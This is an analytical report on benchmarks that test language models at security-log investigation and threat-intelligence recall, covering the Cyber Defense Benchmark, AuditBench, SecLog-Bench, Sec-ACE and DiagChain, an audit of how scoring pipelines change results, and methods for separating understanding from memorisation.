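Fine-tuning was less successful. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 253 successful runs from six attacks and held out two others. Its overall score barely changed, and it did worse on both held-out attacks. On one of them, its correct answers fell from four out of 11 to one. The numbers are small, but the model may have learned details of the six attacks instead of a general way to investigate.

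### Tests that give more help or less

The agent in ExCyTIn learns from each question that an attack took place, where to start and what to find. Three benchmarks from 2026 change how much help the model gets.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the model raw logs and no questions. The researchers' company, Simbian, sells AI agents to security teams. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, which gives the model a limited set of log lines to examine. The team comes from two universities and Google, which also sells security products. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from a mainly academic team, gives the model evidence that the team has already collected and connected.

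| Benchmark | What the model gets | What it must do | Answer key | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A database of 75,000–135,000 Windows log records | Find every malicious event | Detection rules | Missing most events |
| AuditBench | Log lines around an alert or another starting point | Judge an alert, or find one kind of malicious activity | Records of the simulated attacks and checked labels | False alarms |
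| SecLog-Bench | A short set of connected evidence | Decide how far the attack has progressed | Stage labels and reference reasoning, both checked by people | Wrong stages and unreliable reasoning |

### Hunting without a question

The Cyber Defense Benchmark uses public recordings of 106 attack procedures. A program combines them into longer campaigns, shifting the times and disguising the names so that a model can't recognise the recordings. The model searches the logs with database queries and submits the exact time of every event it considers malicious. To pass, it has to find at least half of the malicious events under every ATT&CK tactic.

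None of the five models in the paper passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, submitted 3.8% of the malicious events on average and reached the 50% mark on five of 13 tactics. The other four models didn't reach 50% on any tactic. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that the wider set of models tested for the April 2026 launch did no better.

According to Security Today (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic, from 63% on its best tactic to 25% on Collection. If 25% was its lowest result, the 46% and the 3.8% must be percentages of different things, because a model that finds at least a quarter of the events under every tactic can't find only 3.8% of them in total. The 46% may be a share of kinds of evidence or whole procedures instead of single events.

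The difference matters because one action can create hundreds of log records. If the test counted every record, an analyst who found a few of them and identified the attack would score close to zero, despite having done the important part. The 3.8% is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks the model noticed.

The answer key also limits what the test can show about relations. It comes from Sigma detection rules, so a simple program that ran the same rules over the logs would score close to 100% without connecting any events. An agent doesn't have the rules, so it may have to follow connections between records, but the scoring doesn't measure whether it does.

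Unlike the ExCyTIn questions, the test measures how well an agent investigates without a question to guide it. The agent doesn't know how many malicious events there are or when to stop looking. Claude Opus 4.6 found about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash, at roughly 100 times the cost per run.

Simbian sells systems built around such models, so it benefits commercially if the models fail on their own. This is a reason to look closely at the pass mark, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. The researchers call the pass mark the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised, a much higher standard than being useful to an analyst.

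### Judging evidence that someone else has found

AuditBench has 51 scenarios, 25 recorded in the researchers' laboratory and 26 from a public collection. The logs record low-level activity on Linux and Windows computers, such as a program opening a file or connecting to another machine. In one task, the model decides whether an alert is real. In the other three, it looks for data theft, movement to another computer, or changes that would let the attacker keep access.

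The five models tested often reported harmless activity as an attack, especially when it involved unusual file names or many similar events. Several did well at finding data theft, but only seven scenarios involve it. When the models recognised an attack, their explanations were usually accurate.

This is nearly the opposite of the result on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, where the models missed most malicious events. The two results are compatible because a model that has to search a large database may never retrieve the important records, while one that is given a small set of lines and asked to find an attack may label anything odd as an attack. A benchmark without harmless scenarios would miss these false alarms. AuditBench has 15 harmless scenarios, and ExCyTIn-Bench has none because every question begins with a real attack.

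Anand and colleagues also gave models the laboratory logs in a shorter form, in which each line records an action by a program on a file, a program or a connection. The largest reduction was from 1,782,760 lines to 3,189. Some models, but not all, did better on every task with the shorter form. For the models that improved, part of the original difficulty came from the length or format of the logs.

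SecLog-Bench removes most of the search. The researchers ran 29 attack scenarios and linked each server's activity log to its application log and network traffic. They then cut the results into short sets of evidence, and the model decides which of four labels fits each set:

- preparation: the attacker's request has arrived, but the server hasn't visibly acted on it
- execution: the server has processed the request and carried out an operation for the attacker
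- result: the attack has had a visible effect
- stage unclosed: the evidence isn't sufficient to choose a stage

In one example, an application log shows a request containing a command to display a server's list of user accounts. The application reports success, but that doesn't prove the command ran. The server's activity log shows that it did, and the network traffic shows account records leaving the server. The correct label is "result", and no single log establishes it.

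The best of eight models chose the right label for 44.4% of the 216 sets. The labels are equally common, so guessing would give 25%, and correcting for guessing lowers the best model's score to 26%. The models also had to explain their choices and cite evidence for each claim. Wang and colleagues compared these explanations with reference explanations that people had checked. The highest score was 54.9%, and some correct labels came with faulty reasoning.

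These low scores are the strongest sign that models have difficulty connecting events even when they don't have to search for them. But the researchers invented precise definitions of the four labels for this test. A model could understand how the events connect and still choose "execution" where the annotators considered the evidence insufficient. The explanations help to distinguish this kind of error from a failure to connect the events, although a sound explanation can also differ from the reference.

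### Sec-ACE and the current models

Current models do much better when they have questions to guide them. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduces a benchmark from Cisco, another seller of security products, and compares 28 models on attack, investigation and repair. In the investigation tasks, an agent examines files with ordinary computer tools and answers questions that have an answer key.

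商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the leading scores as of 10 November 2026:

| Type of work | Tasks | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent solves a security problem to find a hidden text | 850 | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Breaking into live systems | 229 | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating attacks | 37, with 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
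| Repairing vulnerabilities | 178 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

The margin of error on the investigation score is at least 4.6 points. It is probably larger, because each investigation has about nine questions and one early mistake can affect several answers.

The results don't establish that attack and investigation are separate skills, or that models good at one tend to be worse at the other. Ten of the 28 models have no attack scores, in eight cases because their providers refuse such tasks or don't offer the models for them. Those ten models hold seven of the eight best defence scores, and they may be just as good at attacking.

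The 76.6% also can't be compared directly with the 60.6% on ExCyTIn-Bench or the 3.8% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, because the models are newer and the tasks are different. But Sec-ACE does show that the low scores from April are not a good description of what models can do in December when asked specific questions.

### Where investigations go wrong

A wrong answer to an ExCyTIn question could mean that the agent never found the right record, or that it found the record but didn't see how it was connected. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the train manufacturer CRRC, separates these possibilities. Its agent has to reconstruct a whole attack as an ordered list of steps and cite log records for each one.

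They started from 23 sets of attack logs, including all eight ExCyTIn attacks, and made three versions of each. One contains only the evidence of the attack, one adds some distracting activity, and one contains a much wider selection of the raw logs. The best of six model configurations reconstructed 39.6% of the 849 steps without an error.

The researchers recorded which relevant evidence each agent had seen and which it cited in its final answer. The difference between the two shows how much evidence the agent lost after finding it:

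| Model | Found and cited | Never found | Found but not cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.9% | 15.5% | 22.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 59.8% | 32.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.1% | 28.0% | 37.9% |

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 cited about the same amount of evidence. GPT-5.5 found more but left more of it out. GLM-5.2 used nearly everything it found but missed a third of the evidence, so a better search system would help it more than it would help GPT-5.5.

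Harmless activity in the logs mainly made evidence harder to find. For attacks with up to five steps, every model saw evidence of every step when the logs contained only attack activity. With the raw logs, the models saw evidence of only 43% to 83% of the steps. The attacks were the same in both cases, so the models didn't need to know any more about how attacks work.

Poor record-keeping may explain much of the evidence that models find but don't use, even though this looks more like a failure to understand connections. Liu and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on 12 cases, first with a search tool alone and then with a system that also kept a running list of the steps, checked each against the evidence and prompted the model to revise them. The share of evidence that the model found but didn't use fell from 31% to 5%, and the share of step pairs in the right order rose from 76% to 94%. The model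 could already connect most of this evidence but needed help keeping track of it. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the researchers didn't test the system's parts separately, so it isn't clear which helped most.

For the stronger models, the most common remaining error was putting steps in the wrong order. These errors don't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood what led to what, because the answer key for most of the longer attacks mainly follows the times in the logs. A program could sort many of the records correctly without knowing anything about attacks. GPT-5.5 put between 83% and 100% of step pairs in the right order, depending on the length of the attack and the amount of other activity. In a long attack, a few wrong pairs can leave many steps out of place. If a model orders each pair correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, a given step in a 16-step attack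 will be in the right order relative to all 15 others 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

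## An audit of eight security benchmarks

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how researchers ask the questions and read the answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices affect scores on eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench, which together have 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose open models, and four open models with extra security training. In the earlier *MEQA*, Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) used people and language models to rate the quality of security benchmarks. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues instead varied the test procedure and measured the effect on scores.

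### Five stages from question to score

Berriche and colleagues treat a score as the product of five stages:

1. Data: the questions and the answer key.
2. Prompt: the instructions, examples and formatting around each question.
3. Inference: the settings with which the model generates its answer, such as the maximum length.
4. Scoring: the program that finds the answer in the model's output and compares it with the key.
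5. Aggregation: the rule for combining the results into one figure.

Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so an early fault can spoil everything after it. For example, the general security test SecEval limits answers to five tokens. The service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for option letters, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

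The researchers could test the last two stages by re-scoring stored answers under a different rule, which isolates the rule's effect exactly. They had to generate new answers to test a prompt or an inference setting, and those answers may differ in content as well as format.

They also had to make some choices themselves. Of the 72 settings they checked, nine for each benchmark, only 28 were specified in the documentation and matched by the released code. Some of the failures they report may therefore come from how they reconstructed procedures that the developers never fully described.

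### Two readable answers in a thousand

In CTIBench's task of naming the weakness behind a vulnerability, Google's open model Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the scoring program could read, out of 1,000. Both were right. The released program leaves unreadable answers out of the calculation, so the score was

correct / readable = 2 / 2 = 100%

Counted over all the questions, it was

correct / total = 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

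Neither figure is a useful estimate of how well Gemma-4 can name weaknesses. Most of its outputs contained no CWE number, and some repeated the same digits, so re-scoring could not have recovered an answer. When Berriche and colleagues generated new answers under a standardized procedure, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

The researchers didn't isolate the cause of the strange outputs, but a formatting problem is a plausible explanation. They ran Gemma-4 themselves, and questions for a model run this way should have particular markers around them. CTIBench's code is for models that run on a provider's servers, and it doesn't specify this formatting.

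Counting unreadable answers as wrong is safer because a model can't raise its score by failing to answer. But the score then depends on both knowledge of weaknesses and the ability to follow a format. Llama-Primus-Nemotron-70B, one of the security models, got only 9.1% of all questions right, although 71.7% of its readable answers were correct. Under the standardized procedure it scored 65.3%. Publishing the share of unreadable answers alongside the score would make such cases easy to spot.

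By contrast, GPT-5.4's and Sonnet 4.6's scores on the weakness tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench changed by half a point or less under the standardized procedure. Unreadable answers therefore probably don't explain the flat results for leading models on these tasks.

### Prompt style and technique names

Scores on AthenaBench's technique task also depend on how the answer is formatted, because the scoring program reads only the last line. Berriche and colleagues tried three prompt styles: the question alone, the question with four worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. Changing the style moved one model's score by 40 points. The median change was 7 points, far more than the 0.2 points that separated GPT-5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original study.

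A model that reasons at length may identify the right technique but leave it out of its last line. But the models generated new answers for each style, so some may also have chosen different techniques. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The audit's own scoring made the results on CTIBench's technique task too low to compare the models. Alam and colleagues gave credit for partly correct lists of techniques, but the audit marks each answer right or wrong, apparently requiring the whole list to match. Even the best model got only five of the 60 descriptions right (8.3%).

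### When two names count as one attacker

Attack groups often have several names. APT28 and Fancy Bear are the same group, so a benchmark that accepts only one of those names will mark some correct answers wrong. CTIBench's released program offers a strict score and a lenient one. The lenient score accepts aliases, but it also gives credit for naming a different group with a known connection to the right one. In one question, the answer key lists SideCopy and Llama 3.3 answered Transparent Tribe, a related group, which earns credit only under the lenient score.

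Berriche and colleagues report that differences in scoring rules change attribution scores by up to 70 points. That figure compares Llama 3.3's 70% on CTIBench under the lenient rule with its 0% on AthenaBench, but the two benchmarks ask different questions. For the same answers, the largest change was 30 points, when the lenient rule raised Qwen3.6's CTIBench score from 32% to 62%. When the researchers applied the same procedure to both benchmarks, Llama 3.3 still scored higher on CTIBench (38%) than on AthenaBench (18%).

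A 30-point change is large enough to reverse many comparisons. Neither rule suits every purpose. Accepting true aliases is clearly right. Giving credit for a related group is reasonable if an analyst wants a lead to follow, but not if the answer will go into a report as an attribution.

The two attribution tests also ranked the ten models quite differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.24 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The researchers blame this mainly on the scoring rules. The tests' small size probably contributes too, since the margin of error can reach 14 points on CTIBench's 50 questions and 10 points on AthenaBench's 100.

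### How much of the testing is recall

Four of the eight benchmarks consist almost entirely of recall questions. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of 2,155 questions as either "knowledge-oriented" or "analytical", and used the majority label for each. More than 95% of the questions in RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, MMLU Computer Security and SecBench were knowledge-oriented.

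Those four supply 64% of the questions in the audit, mostly because RedSage-Bench has 30,000. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) made that benchmark by instructing language models to write closed-book questions about stable facts and procedures. The tasks on weaknesses, techniques, attackers and mitigations in CTIBench and AthenaBench together have 4,210 questions, about 9% of the total. None of the 23 tasks is devoted to links between attack patterns and techniques.

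The "analytical" category covers severity ratings as well as relational questions. The classification also looks unreliable for AthenaBench, which was labeled more than 95% analytical even though 3,000 of its 8,100 questions belong to its knowledge test.

### Checking the answer keys

To look for errors in the answer keys, the researchers picked out 1,140 questions on which at least half the models with readable answers chose the same "wrong" answer. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them against sources such as MITRE's catalogues and the NVD:

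| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key was wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key was right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key and the models were both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Berriche and colleagues warn that 23.8% isn't a general error rate, because they selected these questions for looking suspicious. The method also misses errors in the answer key when the models disagree with each other or make the same mistake as the key. Human reviewers checked 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46.

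AthenaBench accounts for 795 of the 1,140 suspect questions. Some of the apparent errors are disagreements between authorities. In one CTIBench severity question, the answer key uses the NVD's rating of a flaw as a serious threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA rated the same flaw as a threat to availability only. CISA's rating fits better because the flaw's description mentions only denial of service, but the answer key matches the benchmark's stated source.

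### Rankings under one procedure

The standardized procedure uses the same settings wherever a benchmark allows, and GPT-5.4 marks the answers. Because GPT-5.4 is also one of the ten models, Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the other nine models' answers to nearly all the questions. The two sets of marks agreed 99.6% of the time.

Every one of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The largest changes were on MMLU Computer Security, where the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low in the new order. On AthenaBench the correlation was 0.42. Gemma-4 rose from last place to third and GPT-OSS-20B fell from fifth to last, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed first and second.

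For CTIBench, Berriche and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 and say that GPT-OSS-20B falls five places. They say they average only the knowledge, weakness and technique tasks, but averaging their published scores for those tasks gives a correlation of 0.93, and no model moves more than two places. Their ranking may have also included the attribution task, where they changed the scoring rule from lenient to strict.

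The researchers also separated the effect of generating new answers from that of reading answers differently. On AthenaBench, generating new answers changed the models' ranking a lot (a correlation of 0.34), while reading them differently barely changed it (0.99). Publishing raw answers so that others can re-score them is worthwhile, but it wouldn't have corrected this ranking.

The standardized scores also give a fairer comparison of models on relational tasks:

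| Model | Weakness, CTIBench | Weakness, AthenaBench | Technique, AthenaBench | Mitigations, AthenaBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 71.5% | 66.4% | 41.4% |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 68.3% | 51.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.9% | 64.8% | 49.4% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.1% | 61.0% | 29.4% | 10.9% |

RedSage-Qwen3, a security model with 8 billion parameters, matched the two commercial models on CTIBench's weakness task, so inconsistent procedures don't fully explain such results for small models. But it was 5 points behind Sonnet 4.6 on AthenaBench's newer vulnerabilities and far behind on techniques and mitigations. This fits the explanation that such models have mainly learned how the NVD tends to label vulnerabilities.

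Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on mitigations than GPT-5 with web search did in the original study (51.9%). The scoring procedures may differ, but newer models seem to reproduce more of ATT&CK's listed mitigations from memory.

### Does one ability explain the scores?

Berriche and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. They found that a single component explained 95.25% of the variation across the 23 tasks, and concluded that most of the tasks measure the same broad performance. If so, relational tasks would add little to a recall test.

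The method they describe doesn't support that conclusion. Their table has a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardized the columns. This means that they subtracted each *model's* average score and divided by the spread of that model's scores. An invented example shows the problem:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |

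The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. But standardizing each model's scores gives both models +1 on the easy test and −1 on the hard one, so one component explains 100% of the variation. That component reflects that both models score higher on the easy test.

The audit's tasks also differ widely in difficulty. Every model scored at least 75% on RedSage-Bench's questions about command-line tools, and none scored above 8.3% on CTIBench's technique task. Much of the 95.25% may therefore reflect differences in difficulty. The researchers would have to standardize each task's scores across the models to find out whether the tasks measure the same ability.

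Correlations between tasks address the question more directly. Here they are for the standardized scores, first for all ten models and then without GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6:

| Pair of tasks | Ten models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness (CTIBench) and weakness (AthenaBench) | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Weakness (CTIBench) and technique (AthenaBench) | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Weakness (AthenaBench) and technique (AthenaBench) | 0.84 | 0.57 |
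| Weakness (CTIBench) and knowledge (AthenaBench) | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Weakness (AthenaBench) and knowledge (AthenaBench) | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Technique (AthenaBench) and knowledge (AthenaBench) | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Across all ten models, scores on the relational tasks mostly correlate with knowledge test scores about as well as with each other. Most of that correlation depends on the two commercial models, which are better than the rest at nearly everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that models released far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. The same applies to models of very unequal strength.

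Among the other eight models, scores on the relational tasks correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the knowledge test, as we would expect if connecting entries were partly a separate ability. But eight models are far too few to establish this, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.57 runs from about −0.22 to 0.91. RedSage-Qwen3 also strongly influences these correlations, because it was the best of the eight at naming weaknesses but only sixth on the knowledge test.

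Larger studies of general benchmarks also find a dominant component, though it is usually smaller. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounts for about half the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75%, using ten benchmarks and 156 models, and states that a valid analysis of this kind requires more than 100 cases.

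Even a dominant component wouldn't prove that there is only one ability because, as Epoch AI notes, scores would look much the same if developers worked on many unrelated abilities at once. The component may also reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning and language tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he allowed for model size. His analysis supported five or six underlying factors. A similar study of security tasks would need many more models, preferably including many of similar size and general strength.

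Berriche and colleagues state that they study reliability, not whether the benchmarks measure what they claim to, which is the subject of *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Their standardized procedure can ensure that a program reads "CWE-352" correctly from every model's answer, but it does not fix a question whose description already names the weakness.

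## How to separate understanding of relations from memory and guessing

A model can correctly answer a question about how two entries relate because it understands them, because it remembers that someone linked them, or because the wording reveals the answer. A single score can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the model's answers to several versions of the same question often can.

### Hiding the question

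The simplest check for giveaway wording is to show a model the options without the question. If the wording gives nothing away, the model should score about 25% with four options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried this with 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 38.3%. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could usually guess. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Developers therefore need to run this check with the strongest models available and repeat it as models improve.

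Some models favour one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions because it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than the other options. Placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn removes this effect, because a model that ignores the content then averages exactly 25%.

A model that sees only the answer options may infer the question from them, so a high score doesn't always mean the question is bad. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) also asked models to guess the missing question, and counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

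A stronger remedy for questions about catalogue links is to write four questions with the same four techniques as options, making each technique the right answer once. A model given only the options has no basis for changing its answer between questions, so it will get one in four right.

There is little evidence of this kind about security questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives figures implying that the right option was the longest in 12 of 28 questions from the security test WMDP-Cyber, compared with about seven expected by chance.

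### Asking in both directions

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that most language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. The sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" therefore trains a model to produce "Bob" after "Alice", but not "Alice" after "Bob".

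*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem by changing the training data, which raised a small model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models that succeed in both directions seem to store each fact as two separate entries. Success in both directions is therefore only weak evidence of understanding, though failure in one is still good evidence of memorisation.

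The official links between attack patterns and techniques would suit this check well, because about half of them appeared in only one of the two catalogues in the 2021 count. If a model does much worse on those links when asked in the unrecorded direction, but shows no such gap between the two directions on links that both catalogues record, it is probably relying on memory.

CTIConnect has questions in both directions between vulnerabilities and weaknesses, but its scores are weak evidence about reversal because of the problems with its answer key. The reversal check also works only closed-book, because the reversal curse doesn't appear when the fact is in the prompt (*RECALL*, 2025).

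### Replacing numbers and names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiar names help models. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote 12 questions about each, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The questions still required the same reasoning, and the text still contained everything needed to answer them. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7 points.

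When models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the real one. Familiar material therefore seems to make reasoning easier, not just to supply a stored answer. The effect varies between tests. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large drop in performance on one benchmark after the researchers disguised the names, but hardly any on another with about as many names.

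A developer can replace an ATT&CK technique's number with its name, and the name with a description that shares no key words with the answer, but inventing a new technique would defeat the purpose of a catalogue test. Replacing the number matters because models mix up numbers and names. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), every model tested sometimes gave the right technique name with the wrong number, or the reverse. The researchers then tried adding the full list of numbers and names to the prompt, which is a simple way to stop a question about relations from also testing recall of numbers.

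### Keeping links out of training

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a model can answer even private test questions from memory if it has trained on the documents behind them. They name cybersecurity as a field where this is common. One remedy they suggest is to write questions that require information from several sources.

For catalogue relations, this means that the model may have read about both entries but not about the link between them. Holding back whole entries, as Levi and colleagues did for CyberPal.AI, instead tests whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar entry. The two tests can give very different results. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about people and included examples that combined facts about some of them. The models could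 then answer new combined questions about those people, but not about people who had never appeared in such examples.

A developer can test whether a model infers a link by removing that link from both catalogues, and from any graph built on them, before training the model on both descriptions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for security. For a commercial model, experts can instead link some of the 382 attack patterns that have no official technique, or link attack patterns to techniques newer than the model. Blog posts may already mention some of these pairs, so the experts should check for published mentions first.

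### Comparing two hops with one

A model may know two links and still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues called this the "compositionality gap" in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). One way to calculate it is

gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the combined answer right) / (questions with both hops right)

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models answered nearly every single-hop question about 20 chains of facts but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered all the single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the combined ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. A typical error was to stop halfway, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

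Missing facts can't explain all such failures. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question even with all the facts in the prompt. These were research models trained from scratch. Models that write out their reasoning have an easier task because they can note the intermediate answer, so a test should specify whether this is allowed.

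If a model often answers a multi-hop question correctly after failing one of its single hops, it is probably using a shortcut. No security benchmark seems to report results for each multi-hop question alongside those for its single hops, although this would take only two more questions per chain.

### Confirming that the wrong options are wrong

Close distractors, such as those Levi and colleagues used another model to select, need checking because some may be valid answers that the catalogue doesn't list.

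Language models are unreliable at writing distractors. MMLU-Pro is a version of the general test MMLU with extra options written by language models. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%, while the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%. In one question, the right answer was "zero" and a model had added "does not change", which means the same thing.

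Expert checking is slow but feasible. Tighidet and colleagues had an AI agent draft their questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them. The whole process took about 200 hours for 1,200 questions, or 10 minutes each. In security, Suryanto and colleagues used 500 CyberMetric questions that experts had fully verified, though these mainly test recall. For relational questions, two experts could separately try to argue that each distractor is a correct answer, and the developer could drop any distractor that either expert defends successfully.

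### Changing details that don't matter

A model that understands a relation should give the same answer when the wording changes. In Ovcharov's study, three models' scores on the full questions varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across five wordings of the instructions. Scores on security tests can be much more sensitive, as the audit's results on AthenaBench's technique task show.

In a related check on security tasks, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, changed details that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as a report's date or the victim's industry, and measured how often the answer stayed the same. If a model names a different attacker because the date has changed, it wasn't relying only on the attacker's behaviour. Combining the answers to the altered versions also improved results, by up to 11.5 points on detecting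 false flags (clues planted to incriminate someone else).

Consistency alone is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always chooses option A is perfectly consistent. A test also needs small changes that should alter the answer.

### One family of questions

The attack pattern CAPEC-2, Inducing Account Lockout, and its technique, T1531, Account Access Removal, can illustrate most of these checks. Questions 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 below share four options, which describe techniques without naming them:

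- A: making accounts unusable for their owners (T1531)
- B: guessing passwords to get into accounts (T1110)
- C: changing accounts to keep access to them (T1098)
- D: listing the accounts on a system (T1087)

Endpoint Denial of Service would be a poor distractor, because an expert could argue that locking people out denies them a service. The family has eight questions:

1. **By number.** Which technique corresponds to CAPEC-2: T1531, T1110, T1098 or T1087?
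2. **In reverse.** Which attack pattern corresponds to T1531? The options are CAPEC-2 and the numbers of three password-guessing patterns.
3. **By description.** An attacker enters wrong passwords for every employee of a company until nobody can log in. Which technique is this? (A)
4. **Irrelevant change.** The same attack happens at a hospital in a different year. (A)
5. **Relevant change.** The attacker tries two common passwords on each account, stays below the limit for failed logins, and gets into one account. (B)
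6. **First hop.** A website blocks an account for a day after three failed logins. Which attack does this make easier? This question has its own options, and the answer is deliberately failing to log in as someone else.
7. **Two hops.** Which technique would an attacker be using by exploiting that website's rule? (A)
8. **Options only.** The model sees options A to D without a question, and A counts as right.

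One family is too small to judge a model by, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The table shows invented results for 100 such families. The last row repeats the third question for another 100 pairs, which experts have linked but no catalogue lists as linked.

| Question | Model that memorised | Model that exploits cues | Model that understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By number | 96% | 26% | 38% |
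| 2. In reverse | 71% | 24% | 35% |
| 3. By description | 41% | 60% | 93% |
| 4. Irrelevant change | 38% | 59% | 92% |
| 5. Relevant change | 29% | 14% | 90% |
| 6. First hop | 44% | 55% | 90% |
| 7. Two hops | 27% | 59% | 84% |
| 8. Options only | 25% | 58% | 27% |
| By description, unrecorded links | 26% | 57% | 88% |

The model that memorised would easily score highest on a benchmark made only of questions like the first. Its score falls when the direction of the question changes, falls further when descriptions replace the numbers, and is no better than guessing on links that nobody has recorded.

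The model that exploits cues scores about the same on the third question as it does when it sees no question. It probably chooses option A because of how it is worded, so it still chooses A after the relevant change, when the answer is B. Bare numbers contain no cues for it to exploit. Its 57% on unrecorded links shows that badly written options can undermine a test even when the material is new.

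The model that understands the relations is mediocre with catalogue numbers, but an analyst could fix this by giving it the catalogue. It changes its answer when the attacker's aim changes and keeps the same answer when only the victim changes. Its two-hop score also matches the product of its single-hop scores (0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84), so it has no trouble combining the two steps.

Each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the difference between 41% and 38% is too small to be meaningful. Real models will also be mixtures of the three, which is a reason to publish the whole profile instead of an average. CAPEC-2 is an easy case because someone with no security training could probably answer the third question. A real test would need mostly attack patterns that take technical knowledge to follow.

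### Do the questions measure what they claim to?

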